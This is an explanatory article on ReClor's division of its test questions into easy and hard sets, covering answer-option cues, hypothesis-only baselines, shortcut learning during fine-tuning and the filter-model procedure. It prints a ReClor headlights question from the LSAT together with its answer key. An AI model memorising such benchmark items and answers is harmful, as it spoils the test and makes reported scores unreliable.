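# Easy and Hard Test Sets in ReClor and Similar Logical-Reasoning Benchmarks

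## ReClor and why its test questions are divided in two

ReClor is a collection of 6,138 multiple-choice questions in English that test logical reasoning. In *ReClor*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) took most of them from the LSAT and the GMAT, the admission tests for American law schools and for business schools. Researchers use the collection as a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing language models. Unlike most benchmarks, ReClor divides its 1,000 test questions into two sets. The "easy" set holds 440 questions that some models could answer from the answer options alone, and the "hard" set holds the other 560. "Easy" here means easy for models, not necessarily for people.

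By 2020 the best language models had come close to the maximum score on most popular reading tests, but those tests required little logical reasoning. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of two well-known datasets, which found that none of the questions in MCTest and only 1.2% of those in SQuAD required it. Writing logical reasoning questions takes training that the online workers who write questions for many datasets do not have, so Yu and colleagues took theirs from professional exams.

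### A sample question

One ReClor question, from the February 1997 LSAT, begins with a short passage about headlights. Where headlights are optional in good visibility, drivers who always use them are less likely to have a collision than those who use them only when visibility is poor. Yet official records show that making headlights compulsory at all times does not reduce the total number of collisions. The question is which of four options, if true, does most to resolve this apparent conflict.

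- A: Where headlights are optional, a quarter of drivers have them on during the day in fine weather.
- B: Nobody except very careful drivers switches headlights on without a legal duty to do so.
- C: The places that make headlights compulsory often have poor visibility by day.
- D: Enforcing a compulsory headlight law poses no special problems.

The right answer is B. Careful drivers have fewer collisions and are also the ones who leave their headlights on, so headlight use is a sign of careful driving but doesn't make anyone safer. A law requiring all drivers to use headlights wouldn't make careless drivers more careful.

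The wrong options are distractors. C is a good one because it would explain why the compulsory law fails to help, but it does not explain why drivers who always use headlights do better where headlights are optional. Dave Killoran of the test-preparation company PowerScore told a forum user who had picked C that the LSAT's makers rated the question 4 out of 5 for difficulty. C was also the most popular wrong answer.

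The question had five options on the real exam. The original appears in *Logical Reasoning Sample Questions 7 – 10* on LawHub, the practice site of the LSAT's makers, and its extra distractor concerns places that forbid headlights in good visibility. To comply with the fair-use rules of copyright law, Yu and colleagues shuffled the options of every question and deleted one wrong option at random. This raised the expected score from blind guessing from 20% to 25%. Because the deletion was random, roughly one question in four must have lost its most tempting distractor. Difficulty ratings from the exam are therefore only a rough guide to difficulty in ReClor.

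### Where the questions come from and what they ask

Of ReClor's questions, 91.22% come from real GMAT and LSAT exams, and the rest come from practice exams. The dataset has 4,638 questions for training models, 500 for validation (checking a model during development) and 1,000 for the final test. According to Yu and colleagues' code page, researchers get a test score by submitting a model's predicted answers to a public scoring server.

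ReClor's passages average about 74 words, against 322 in RACE, a larger dataset built from English exams for Chinese school pupils. Its answer options average about 21 words, against 5 in RACE, which leaves more room for right and wrong answers to differ in wording.

Yu and colleagues sorted the test questions by hand into 17 types. These are the largest:

| Question type | Share of test questions | What the reader has to do |
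|---|---|---|
| Identify a flaw | 11.7% | Find the error in an argument |
| Necessary assumptions | 11.4% | Find a claim that must be true for the argument to work |
| Weaken | 11.3% | Find information that would weaken an argument |
| Strengthen | 9.4% | Find information that would strengthen it |
| Explain or resolve | 8.4% | Explain a puzzling situation, as in the headlights question |
| Principle | 6.5% | Identify a principle or match a case to one |
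| Most strongly supported | 5.6% | Find the statement that the passage best supports |
| Implication | 4.6% | Find what follows logically from the premises |

Eight smaller types, such as identifying the point on which two speakers disagree, each make up between 1.3% and 3.6% of the questions. The remaining 7.3% fit none of the named types. Little of this is formal deduction, since test takers have to work out what must follow from the premises in only some types. In most, they judge an argument written in ordinary prose and choose the best of the available options.

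Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) built a similar benchmark, *LogiQA*, from China's civil-service exam. It has 8,678 four-option questions in Chinese and in English translation. When they withheld the passage, their best model's accuracy fell from 35.31% to 28.92%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and they concluded that the dataset had no strong bias. The survey *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later edition with 15,937 entries.

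Both benchmarks are still in use. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists them among the standard tests of reasoning in natural language. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new model, includes 1,000 ReClor questions in its evaluation.

### What a model can learn from the training questions

The models that Yu and colleagues tested, among them BERT and RoBERTa, had already been pre-trained on large amounts of general text. Fine-tuning trains such a model further to adapt it to one benchmark. For each training question, the model scores each of the four options separately, taking the passage, the question and that option as one string of text. The option with the highest score counts as its answer. Training then adjusts the model so that right options score higher and wrong ones lower.

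This procedure does not specify how the model should arrive at its scores, so any regularity that separates right options from wrong ones will reduce the training error, whether or not it involves logic. One such regularity is a cue, which is a feature of the options that correlates with being right or wrong regardless of the passage. Papers also call it an artifact or a bias. A shortcut is a way of answering that relies on cues instead of the skill the question is meant to test. The two terms are distinct because a question can contain a cue that a particular model does not use.

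Some cues are crude, such as the length of an answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined HaluEval QA, a dataset that pairs accurate answers with invented ones. The invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a program could do very well by picking the shorter answer without reading the question. The paper also examined TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. There, a classifier using six features of an answer's wording, mainly how often it contained a negation, told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

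Cues in exam questions are likely to be subtler. A practised test-taker who saw only the four options for the headlights question, without the passage or the question itself, might well pick B, because a hidden difference between two groups of drivers seems like the sort of answer examiners reward. The guess would be right and would involve some knowledge of how arguments go wrong, but the test-taker would not be answering the question, having never read it.

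### The precedent in sentence pairs

The worry about cues in ReClor came from work on a simpler task, natural language inference. A model is given a premise and a hypothesis, each one sentence, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The largest datasets for this task came from online workers. For the Stanford dataset, SNLI, each worker received an image caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

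Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises that the task in principle requires. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset that covers more genres, it reached 53.9%, compared with 35.4%.

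The researchers traced this to the habits of people writing quickly. To contradict a caption, workers often added a negation such as "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write a sentence that followed from the caption, they made it vaguer, so that a dog became an animal. For the in-between label, they added a detail the caption did not settle, often a purpose, which made those sentences longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. One sample answer described two dogs in a field as animals outdoors, and another said that puppies were running to catch a stick.

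Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of check on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model beat the most-common-label baseline on six of them and gained nothing on the other four. On one of the six, which tests what a sentence implies about the people and things in it, the model scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. Because only some datasets had the problem, builders had to test their own to know whether it was affected.

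Poliak and colleagues also described two ways a model might answer without the premise, and the difference matters directly for ReClor. The model may be using background knowledge about the world, which is arguably part of understanding language, or statistical accidents of the dataset. A hypothesis-only model's accuracy does not show which it is using.

The idea of dividing a test set also comes from this work. Gururangan and colleagues called the test items that their classifier got right "easy" and the ones it got wrong "hard", then scored three leading models trained on both sentences. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues and that earlier results had overstated progress. Even on the hard items, though, the best model scored far above the third or so that guessing would give.

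They gave two warnings about the split. First, hard items may still contain cues. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in the other two classes and becomes a new cue against contradiction. Second, easy items can involve real inference. A model that has learned that a dog is an animal has learned something about meaning. In their view, the fault lies in the mix of items rather than in any single item that contains a cue.

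Later work suggests that the problem also affects models newer than those of 2018 and data not written by online workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports hypothesis-only cues in sentence pairs that language models wrote. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted all the nouns from test items and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each system kept. Systems that answered directly kept 36–72% on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose writers had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models. The one system that reasoned before answering, Grok 4.7, showed little difference between the two datasets.

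Another possible explanation is that the models had memorised MultiNLI. To rule this out, the researchers wrote 368 new items that could not have been in any model's training data. All eight language models kept more of their accuracy on items in MultiNLI's style than on items written to avoid its cues.

### The claim of 2020

Yu and colleagues expected the same problem in ReClor, even though its questions come from professional examiners who write distractors to tempt people. They found some support for this when models trained on the options alone got more than 40% of the test questions right. They put the questions that at least one such model answered correctly in every training run into the easy set, and the rest into the hard set. They then tested models that had the full question. These models did well on the easy set, which Yu and colleagues attributed to an "outstanding ability to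 capture biases" in the data, but scored near chance on the hard set. Graduate students, they reported, did about equally well on both. They concluded that current models were far from real logical reasoning, and hoped that other researchers would adopt similar splits.

ReClor attributes the gap between models' easy and hard scores to missing reasoning, which requires three assumptions. The first is that the easy questions are easy because of cues, though some may have entered the set by luck and others may be answerable from sensible background knowledge. The second is that models still rely on those cues when they can read the passage, though a model may instead reason its way to the right answer and get the same score. The third is that a low score on the hard set reflects weak reasoning. However, that set was built by removing the questions that option-only models answered correctly,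 and this selection alone might lower accuracy somewhat, at least for models similar to those used for the selection.

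## Finding cues in the answer options

Before training any model, a benchmark's builders can look for cues by counting. Yu and colleagues counted which words appear in the right and wrong options of ReClor's training questions and compared the options' lengths. The right and wrong options differed only slightly on both measures. Yet models trained on the options alone did far better than guessing, so they must have relied mostly on cues that simple counts miss.

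### Scoring single words

The word count gives each word a score, the share of its occurrences that fall in right options:

p(right | word) = count(word, right) / count(word)

One option in four is right, so a word unconnected with the answer should score about 25%. (In ReClor the figure is nearer 26%, because right options are slightly longer and hold slightly more than a quarter of the text.)

Yu and colleagues listed the ten highest-scoring words among those that occur at least 20 times. "Motive" came first, with 15 of its 23 occurrences (65.2%) in right options, compared with about 6 expected by chance. The word fragment "ce" was in a right option 15 times out of 24, and "thereby" 14 times out of 25. The other seven, including "warm", "consequence" and "interfere", scored between 52.0% and 52.4%.

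All ten words occur between 21 and 25 times, just above the cut-off. Scores based on few occurrences vary most by chance, so ranking by score alone tends to put the rarest eligible words at the top.

"Motive" was right 15 times out of 23, but it came top of a long list of words, and the longer the list, the more likely it is that some word does this well by luck. For a single word chosen in advance, chance would produce a result at least that good about once in 18,000 tries. The probability that at least one word does so is about 5% with 1,000 words and about 24% with 5,000. The evidence for "warm" is much weaker. It was right 11 times out of 21, which chance matches about once in 150 tries, so six or so of 1,000 equally rare words would do as well.

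Yu and colleagues do not report how many words they examined, so readers cannot tell how many of the ten arose by chance. *CKBP v2* (2023), which presents a benchmark of commonsense knowledge, does report flagging 83 of the 3,852 words examined.

They used a test from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, which takes account of both a word's score and how often it occurs:

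z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the word's score, p₀ is the score expected by chance (0.25 for ReClor) and n is the number of occurrences. To allow for the length of the list, Gardner and colleagues divided their 1% significance level by the number of words, which was 28,000 for the sentence-pair dataset SNLI. A word then needs a z of about 5. At ReClor's base rate, a word with 23 occurrences would have to score about 70%, so "motive" would fail. A word with 1,000 occurrences would pass with about 32%. (The formula is an approximation that works best for large counts. For a word as rare as "motive", the exact probability is safer.)

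In SNLI the test picked out many common words, such as "for" and "to", that lean only slightly toward one label. A ranking by score would have missed them. Gardner and colleagues also gave a model trained on SNLI single words in place of sentences. The model's average probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly tied to that label than for the 50 least tied to it. They caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

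A cue also has to occur often enough to matter. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) measured this on a task with two options per question. It defined a cue's coverage as the share of questions in which the cue appears in only one option, and its productivity as the share of those questions in which that option is right. The word "not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%.

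ReClor's top ten words fall far short of that. Together they occur 235 times in the training options, including 129 times in correct options, compared with about 59 expected by chance. Choosing options by these words would therefore add at most about 70 correct answers across 4,638 questions, or 1.5 percentage points.

Even a common cue may not carry over to new questions. In Niven and Kao's data, choosing the option with "not" when only one option contained it was correct 65% of the time in the training set but 52% in the test set. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. It is safer to find cues in one part of a dataset and check them in another.

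### Option length

Right options in ReClor average 23.06 words and wrong ones 21.82, a difference of about 6%. Always choosing the longest option would do little better than guessing. The exact gain depends on how much the lengths vary within a question, which Yu and colleagues do not report. If the lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 to 10 words, the longest option would be right about 28% to 31% of the time.

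But an average can obscure a stronger cue in part of the data. Right options might be much longer than wrong ones in one type of question and about the same length in the others, and a model could combine length with other cues. A more direct check is to count, for each question type, how often the right option is the longest of the four.

The cues in machine-written questions can be much stronger. Ermilov (2026), in *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience*, had a language model write 505 questions from textbooks and a university course. In the first version, right options averaged 86.6 characters and wrong ones 69.8, and the right option was the longest in more than 55% of questions. "Always" occurred 49 times, only in wrong options, and "may" occurred 13 times, only in right ones. Even a rare word can be strong evidence if it is concentrated enough in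 right or wrong options. "May" occurred less often than "motive", which occurred 23 times, but the probability that all 13 uses would be in right options by chance is about 1 in 67 million.

Option length can also influence models that have other evidence available. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that models answering questions about images favour long options when the options differ only subtly, often contradicting what the image shows. In one model, this preference appeared in the middle layers, before the model had reached an answer.

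### Why expert-written questions contain cues

Teachers have long known about such cues. *An Automatic Question Usability Evaluation Toolkit* (Moore et al., 2024) uses a list of 19 common flaws in multiple-choice questions, including correct options that are longer and more detailed than the rest, absolute terms, and implausible distractors.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 12 benchmarks against a list of this kind. Questions from student exams had far fewer flaws than those written by online workers or machines, but the same five flaws, including implausible distractors, were the most common in both groups. ReClor was not among the 12 benchmarks, so this is only indirect evidence about it.

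Some cues follow from the logic of the questions, even when the examiners make no mistakes. In one ReClor question, the reader has to find what can be inferred from a passage about children who learn to read by the "whole-language" method. A distractor states that the method "invariably succeeds" in teaching a certain skill. The right answer begins with "Some children" and states only that these children "are not prevented" from learning another skill. Cautious claims are easier to prove than sweeping ones, so the right answers to inference questions tend to be cautious. The coaching company Velocity LSAT tells students torn between two options in such a question to choose the more softly worded one.

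In other question types, strong wording suggests that an answer is right. In the LSAT forum post *watch out for this trap answer*, TheLawgicTutor advises looking for stronger wording in questions that ask what would strengthen or weaken an argument, or what assumption would be sufficient to prove it. In one ReClor question of the last type, a geologist argues that a method of forecasting earthquakes is unlikely to be useful because it cannot tell slight tremors from damaging quakes. The right answer is that no method is likely to be useful unless its predictions "always" make this distinction, since a weaker claim would not make the argument valid.

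Word scores are limited because a word such as "always" could score close to 25% over the whole dataset and still be informative within each question type. A model given only the options may be able to infer the question type from their style, since options that describe a reasoning error look different from options that state a new fact.

The coaching company BARBRI warns in *LSAT Tip! Beware of Tips…* that test-makers have access to the same preparation materials as students and often write questions that defeat the shortcuts in them. Cues in real exams are therefore probably weaker than the coaches' rules suggest.

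Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of a biased writer to show that even a weak habit can skew a dataset. Suppose a certain word would naturally be equally common under two labels, but the writer discards a draft with probability r whenever the word appears with the first label. The share of the word's occurrences that fall under the second label then rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r), which is about 56% if r is 0.2. Collecting more questions from the same writer makes this bias easier to detect but does not reduce it.

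Wang, Jian and Yang (2024), in *Thought-Path Contrastive Learning via Premise-Oriented Data Augmentation for Logical Reading Comprehension*, provide some evidence about ReClor's distractors. To produce extra training questions, they had GPT-4 rewrite passages from ReClor and LogiQA 2.0 so that a wrong option became right. They removed the rewrites that did not work and gave three main reasons for the failures. Some options were too absolute for the question, with words such as "must" or "can't". Others went against common sense because their writers had meant them to be wrong. The other failures came from the difficulty of the reasoning.

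Wang and colleagues call the first two kinds of option unsuitable as right answers, and a reader could rule them out without seeing the passage. The researchers do not report how many of these options there were, and GPT-4's failure to write a suitable passage does not prove that no such passage exists. Elimination alone could explain the answer-only results only if these options were very common, because ruling out one distractor in every question would raise the expected score from 25% to only 33%.

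### How fine-tuning picks up a cue

During fine-tuning, the model converts its scores for the four options into probabilities that add up to 1. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the right option's probability, p. It pushes the right option's score up by an amount equal to 1 − p and each wrong option's score down by an amount equal to that option's own probability. At the start, when all four probabilities are about 25%, the upward push on the right option is about 0.75 and the downward push on each wrong one is about 0.25.

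To see what this does to a cue, take a very simple model that has one adjustable number for each word and adds it to an option's score wherever the word occurs. Over the whole training set, the first push on a word's number is:

n × (p(right | word) − 0.25)

For "motive", this is 15 × 0.75 − 8 × 0.25, or 9.25. A word that occurs 1,000 times and scores 26% gets a push of 10. A common word that scores barely above chance can therefore affect training more than the word at the top of the list. Real language models do not have a single number for each word, but training puts the same kind of push on any feature of an option that they can represent, including its tone or sentence pattern.

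Niven and Kao point out that when a model scores options separately, a cue in an option is enough to raise its score, whatever the passage and the rest of the question contain. Reasoning is harder to learn because the same option can be right after one passage and wrong after another. The model has to form a feature that links the passage to the option before training can strengthen that feature.

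### When models learn shortcuts

In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether models learn shortcuts before other ways of answering. They made a shortcut version and a challenging version of each of several thousand reading questions. In one set, the passage for the shortcut version of a "when" question contained only one date, so the model could pick it without understanding the rest. The passage for the challenging version contained several dates, and the model had to recognise a paraphrase to choose between them.

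BERT learned the shortcut versions faster. Its F1 score, which measures the overlap between a model's answer and the right one, reached 90% on its training questions after 250 steps, compared with 350 for the challenging versions. BERT also needed less capacity for the shortcut versions. When the researchers blocked part of its last layer, it could reach 91% on them with 96 units but needed 384 on the challenging ones.

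They then trained models on mixtures of the shortcut and challenging versions. BiDAF, an older reading model, scored 69% on challenging test questions after training on challenging questions alone, but 55% when 90% of its training questions had shortcuts. In the mixed runs, the gap between its scores on the two versions widened quickly during the first 300 steps. The gap peaked at 27 points and then fell to 24 with 10% shortcut questions in training, but stayed wide with 90%.

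Lai and colleagues suggest that once a model can answer most of the training questions with a shortcut, it learns little else from the few that remain. This is consistent with the loss described above, whose gradient shrinks as the probability of the right answer approaches 1. The result applies only partly to ReClor, because these shortcuts involved matching the question to the passage, whereas ReClor's cues are in the options. The cues found in ReClor also answer far fewer than 90% of the questions, so training should do more to teach a model to use the passage.

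Theoretical work supports the same order of learning. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a small network trained on artificial data. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input, the cue, matches the label in most examples. They proved that the network learns the cue first and exponentially fast, and that a stronger cue hinders learning of the real rule. When the cue matches the label in nearly every example, the network mislabels almost all the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the rule if the cue were absent.

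When the cue was less reliable, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule too, without forgetting the cue. This is closer to ReClor's situation, though a two-layer network is much simpler than a language model. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, also for a simplified model, that a cue is learned faster early in training if it is common enough and strong enough relative to the real feature. In an image experiment in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), a network first learned to recognise digits by their colour but later relied mainly on the digits themselves.

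### How far word counts go

FastText, one of the models in the ReClor paper, shows what word statistics can achieve without any grasp of argument. It treats a text as an unordered collection of words and short phrases, averages them, and scores each option independently. Adding the passage makes almost no difference because it is the same for all four options and shifts their scores by nearly the same amount.

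FastText scored 30.8% on the whole test set, 40.2% on the easy set and 23.4% on the hard set. It answered about 177 of the 440 easy questions correctly, compared with 110 expected from guessing, and about 131 of the 560 hard ones, compared with 140. The shortfall on the hard set is within the range of chance, but the overall score of 308 out of 1,000 is more than four standard errors above the 250 expected. Word statistics learned from the training questions therefore help on the test questions, but only in the easy set. Part of the difference between the two sets follows from how they were formed.

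FastText gained only about 6 points over guessing, while pre-trained models that saw just the options gained about 18. Word counts of this kind can account for roughly a third of the gain from the options alone. The rest may come from word order, combinations of words, or background knowledge about which claims are plausible.

Niven and Kao saw a similar difference on their two-option task. Given the options alone, a model that averaged word vectors had a mean score of 57%, and BERT had a mean score of 66%. On the questions that were easy for BERT, it relied less on "not", the strongest single cue, than the simpler models did. It had learned when to ignore "not" and use other cues, which a list of word scores would not show.

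## Building the two sets with models that see only the options

Word counts miss most of the cues in ReClor, so Yu and colleagues used language models to find the questions that contain these cues. They fine-tuned five models on the answer options alone and used the results to divide the test questions into easy and hard sets.

### The procedure

The five filter models (answer-only models whose results decide which set a question goes into) were GPT, GPT-2, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. All date from 2018 or 2019, and Yu and colleagues used small versions. GPT and GPT-2 were trained to predict the next word of a text, BERT and RoBERTa to fill in hidden words, and XLNet to predict words in varying orders.

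Anyone who wants to repeat the procedure would take these steps:

1. Delete the passage and the question from every item, so that only the four options remain.
2. Fine-tune one of the models on the training questions in this form.
3. List the test questions that the trained model answers correctly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with three other seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the questions.
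5. Keep the questions that appear on all four lists.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other four models and merge the five resulting lists. The merged list is the easy set, and the remaining test questions are the hard set.

This takes 20 training runs. In Yu and colleagues' settings for ReClor, each run goes through the training questions 10 times in batches of 24, and no input may exceed 256 tokens (words or word fragments). The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, peaks at 0.0000625 for GPT and GPT-2, 0.00002 for BERT and XLNet, and 0.00001 for RoBERTa. It rises during the first tenth of training and then falls steadily.

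Someone who follows these steps may still get a slightly different easy set. Yu and colleagues report on their code page that large models gave different results on two types of graphics card, and they suggest trying other seeds when results do not match. Step 3 is also harder for outsiders, because the public scoring server gives only a model's accuracy, not its result on each question. They can still run the procedure on the 500 validation questions, whose answers come with the dataset.

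As a formula, let C(m, s) be the set of test questions that model m answers correctly after training with seed s. The questions that the model always gets right are

A(m) = C(m, 1) ∩ C(m, 2) ∩ C(m, 3) ∩ C(m, 4)

and the two sets are

Easy = A(GPT) ∪ A(GPT-2) ∪ A(BERT) ∪ A(XLNet) ∪ A(RoBERTa)

Hard = Test − Easy

Here ∩ (intersection) means the questions that several lists share, and ∪ (union) means the questions on at least one of them.

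A toy test with six questions, two filter models and four seeds illustrates the rule. Each tick is a right answer and each cross a wrong one, in order from seed 1 to seed 4.

| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | Easy |
| 2 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✗ ✗ ✓ ✗ | Easy |
| 3 | ✗ ✓ ✗ ✗ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | Easy |
| 4 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ | ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ | Hard |
| 5 | ✗ ✗ ✓ ✗ | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | Hard |
| 6 | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✗ ✓ ✗ ✗ | Hard |

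Model 1 got questions 1 and 2 right with every seed, and model 2 got questions 1 and 3 right with every seed, so the easy set is {1, 2, 3}. Question 4 goes into the hard set even though six of its eight answers were right, because each model missed it once. Question 2 had only five right answers but counts as easy because model 1 never missed it. If the builders had stopped after three seeds, question 4 would have been easy too.

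### What the five models found

The real filter models gave these results:

| Filter model | Test questions right in all four runs | Average test accuracy | Average validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 245 | 42.6% | 46.8% |
| GPT | 238 | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| BERT-base | 234 | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| XLNet-base | 225 | 43.2% | 47.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 200 | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| Union of the five lists | 440 | – | – |
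| Guessing | 3.9 | 25.0% | 25.0% |

To exclude lucky guesses, Yu and colleagues required a model to answer a question correctly in all four runs. A model that guessed at random would do this on only 0.39% of questions. The requirement roughly halved each model's list of correctly answered questions. GPT-2 answered 426 questions correctly in an average run and 245 (58% as many) in all four. For RoBERTa, the figures were 417 and 200 (48%).

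All five models scored higher on the validation questions than on the test questions. RoBERTa had the best validation accuracy and the worst test accuracy. One likely reason is that the public code records the best validation result in each run, and the best of several noisy results tends to be too high. Chance differences between the two sets of questions may also have contributed, because accuracy on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points.

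The five lists have 1,142 entries but only 440 different questions, so the average easy question is on 2.6 lists. If the lists had been independent, they would have contained about 727 different questions. The models therefore tended to succeed on the same questions, presumably because they had learned many of the same cues. They did not all learn the same cues, however, since GPT-2's list, the longest, has 245 questions and the other four models added 195 more.

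### How the rule affects the size of the easy set

The count of 440 easy questions depends on the number of seeds and models used, as well as on the questions. Adding a seed can only shorten a model's list, because the model must answer each question correctly in one more run, while adding a model can only lengthen the merged list.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose that every run of every filter model has the same probability q of answering a certain question correctly, and that the runs are independent. With M models and S seeds, ReClor's rule puts this question into the easy set with probability

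1 − (1 − q^S)^M

The next table applies this formula, or the equivalent formula for a different rule, to two imaginary questions. The models answer one correctly in half of their runs and the other in 90%.

| Rule for counting a question as easy | Question with q = 50% | Question with q = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five models is right with its only seed | 96.9% | over 99.9% |
| At least one of five models is right with all four seeds (ReClor) | 27.6% | 99.5% |
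| At least one of five models is right with all ten seeds | 0.5% | 88.3% |
| A single model is right with all four seeds | 6.3% | 65.6% |
| At least one of five models is right with three or more of four seeds | 84.6% | over 99.9% |
| All five models are right with all four seeds | under 0.1% | 12.2% |

With one seed, nearly every question of either kind would count as easy. Ten seeds would separate the two kinds better than four, but would lose some questions that the models almost always get right and would take 50 training runs instead of 20.

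Replacing "all runs" with "most runs" would triple the chance that the half-right question counts as easy. It would also move questions like question 4 in the toy example out of the hard set. A person looking at the results would probably call these questions easy. The choice depends on whether it is worse to leave some questions with cues in the hard set, as a strict rule does, or to put more questions without cues into the easy set, as a lenient rule does.

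Real filter models differ more than this calculation assumes. One model may have learned a cue that answers a question every time, while another has not learned it at all. Yu and colleagues gave this as their reason for taking the union, since "intuitively different models may learn different biases". Had they kept only the questions that all five models always got right, the easy set would have held at most 175 questions. (Each of the 440 questions takes up at least one of the 1,142 entries. The 702 that remain are enough to put 175 questions on all four other lists.)

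The kind of filter can matter as much as the number of filters. *FarsTail* (Amirkhani, AzariJafari et al., 2020) divided the 1,564 test items of a Persian sentence-pair dataset into easy and hard sets twice, once with each of two filter models. Both models labeled the same 497 items easy and the same 313 hard, but their labels differed on the other 754. Taking every item that either model labeled easy would put 80% of the items in the easy set, while requiring both labels would put only 32% there. Unlike ReClor's filter models, these two agreed on easy items barely more often than they would have if their results were independent, which suggests that they picked up different cues.

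Model size seems to have made little difference in ReClor. Yu and colleagues trained the larger versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on the options alone, and these models scored between 42.4% and 43.2% on the test questions, about the same as the smaller versions. A newer model might answer more questions from the options alone, either because it detects subtler cues or because it has learned more facts about the world. In the second case, using it as the filter would add questions to the easy set in which one option is the most believable. The 440 easy questions are those that five models from 2018 and 2019 could answer reliably without the passage or question, and the other questions may contain cues that only a newer model can use.

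Repeated runs matter more when taking the union of the questions that models answer correctly than when taking the intersection. In *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025) gave five models the image and answer options but not the question. On the five benchmarks for which they report both figures, at least one model was right on 78.6% to 93.7% of questions, and all five models were right on 13.7% to 35.4%.

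The high figures are less striking when compared with chance. If n models guess independently among k options, at least one is right with probability 1 − (1 − 1/k)^n, which is 76% for five models and four options. Zhang and colleagues give a version of this formula that lowers the exponent when some of the models depend on one another. The figures for questions that all five models answer correctly are much stronger evidence, since five guessing models would all be right on only 0.1% of four-option questions. ReClor's rule has some of the benefit of both methods because it requires runs of the same model to agree, but not different models.

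### Dividing only the test questions

Yu and colleagues did not divide the training or validation questions, so later researchers have mostly had to use them undivided. In *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text*, for example, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2021) used the 500 validation questions as a single set and reported separate scores only for the 440 easy and 560 hard test questions. A developer who compares two versions of a model by validation accuracy therefore cannot tell whether the better one improved on questions with cues or on the others.

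Dividing the validation set into easy and hard questions would need no more training, because each of the 20 filter runs could also answer its questions. If the share of easy questions matched the test set's, there would be about 220 easy and 280 hard ones. Each run's best checkpoint should be chosen using other questions, because choosing it on these would make the easy set slightly too large.

Sorting the training questions into easy and hard takes more work, because a model may have memorized the answers to questions it trained on. A builder could divide the questions into five parts, train the filter models on four and apply them to the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once, which takes 100 runs in total. Researchers could then train on hard questions alone, or check whether a model learns its shortcuts mainly from the easy ones.

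The rule does not guarantee that the hard questions are unbiased, although Wang and colleagues call them "the unbiased instances". A question stays in the hard set if every filter model misses it at least once. Its options may still contain a cue that works in three runs out of four, that none of the five models learned, or that points to a distractor.

### Other ways to divide a benchmark

Gururangan and colleagues trained a single fastText classifier on the hypotheses alone, and the items it got wrong form the hard subsets of SNLI and MultiNLI. It mislabeled 33% of the SNLI test items, and 46% and 48% of the items in MultiNLI's two test sets. Two other classifiers gave similar results. These easy sets probably contain more lucky guesses than ReClor's, because one correct answer was enough to make an item easy and a guess among three labels is right about a third of the time.

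Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, defined "hard" more narrowly on the same datasets. They collected words and short phrases that occurred in at least 50 training items and usually went with one label (the threshold was 80% for SNLI and 70% for MultiNLI). A test item is easy if all such phrases in its hypothesis are associated with the right label, and hard if all of them are associated with a wrong one. One hard hypothesis describes a gentleman "with no chest hair". The word "no" usually goes with contradiction, but this hypothesis follows from its premise. Items with conflicting phrases belong to neither set, and the two sets together contain 2,087 of SNLI's roughly 10,000 test items.

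All six models in that study scored 7 to 10 points lower on this hard SNLI set than on Gururangan and colleagues' version. RoBERTa, for instance, scored 75.8% on this set and 82.7% on theirs. We would expect this if misleading cues do more harm than missing ones. ReClor's hard set mixes questions with misleading cues and questions with none, and knowing that a question is in the set isn't enough to tell which kind it is.

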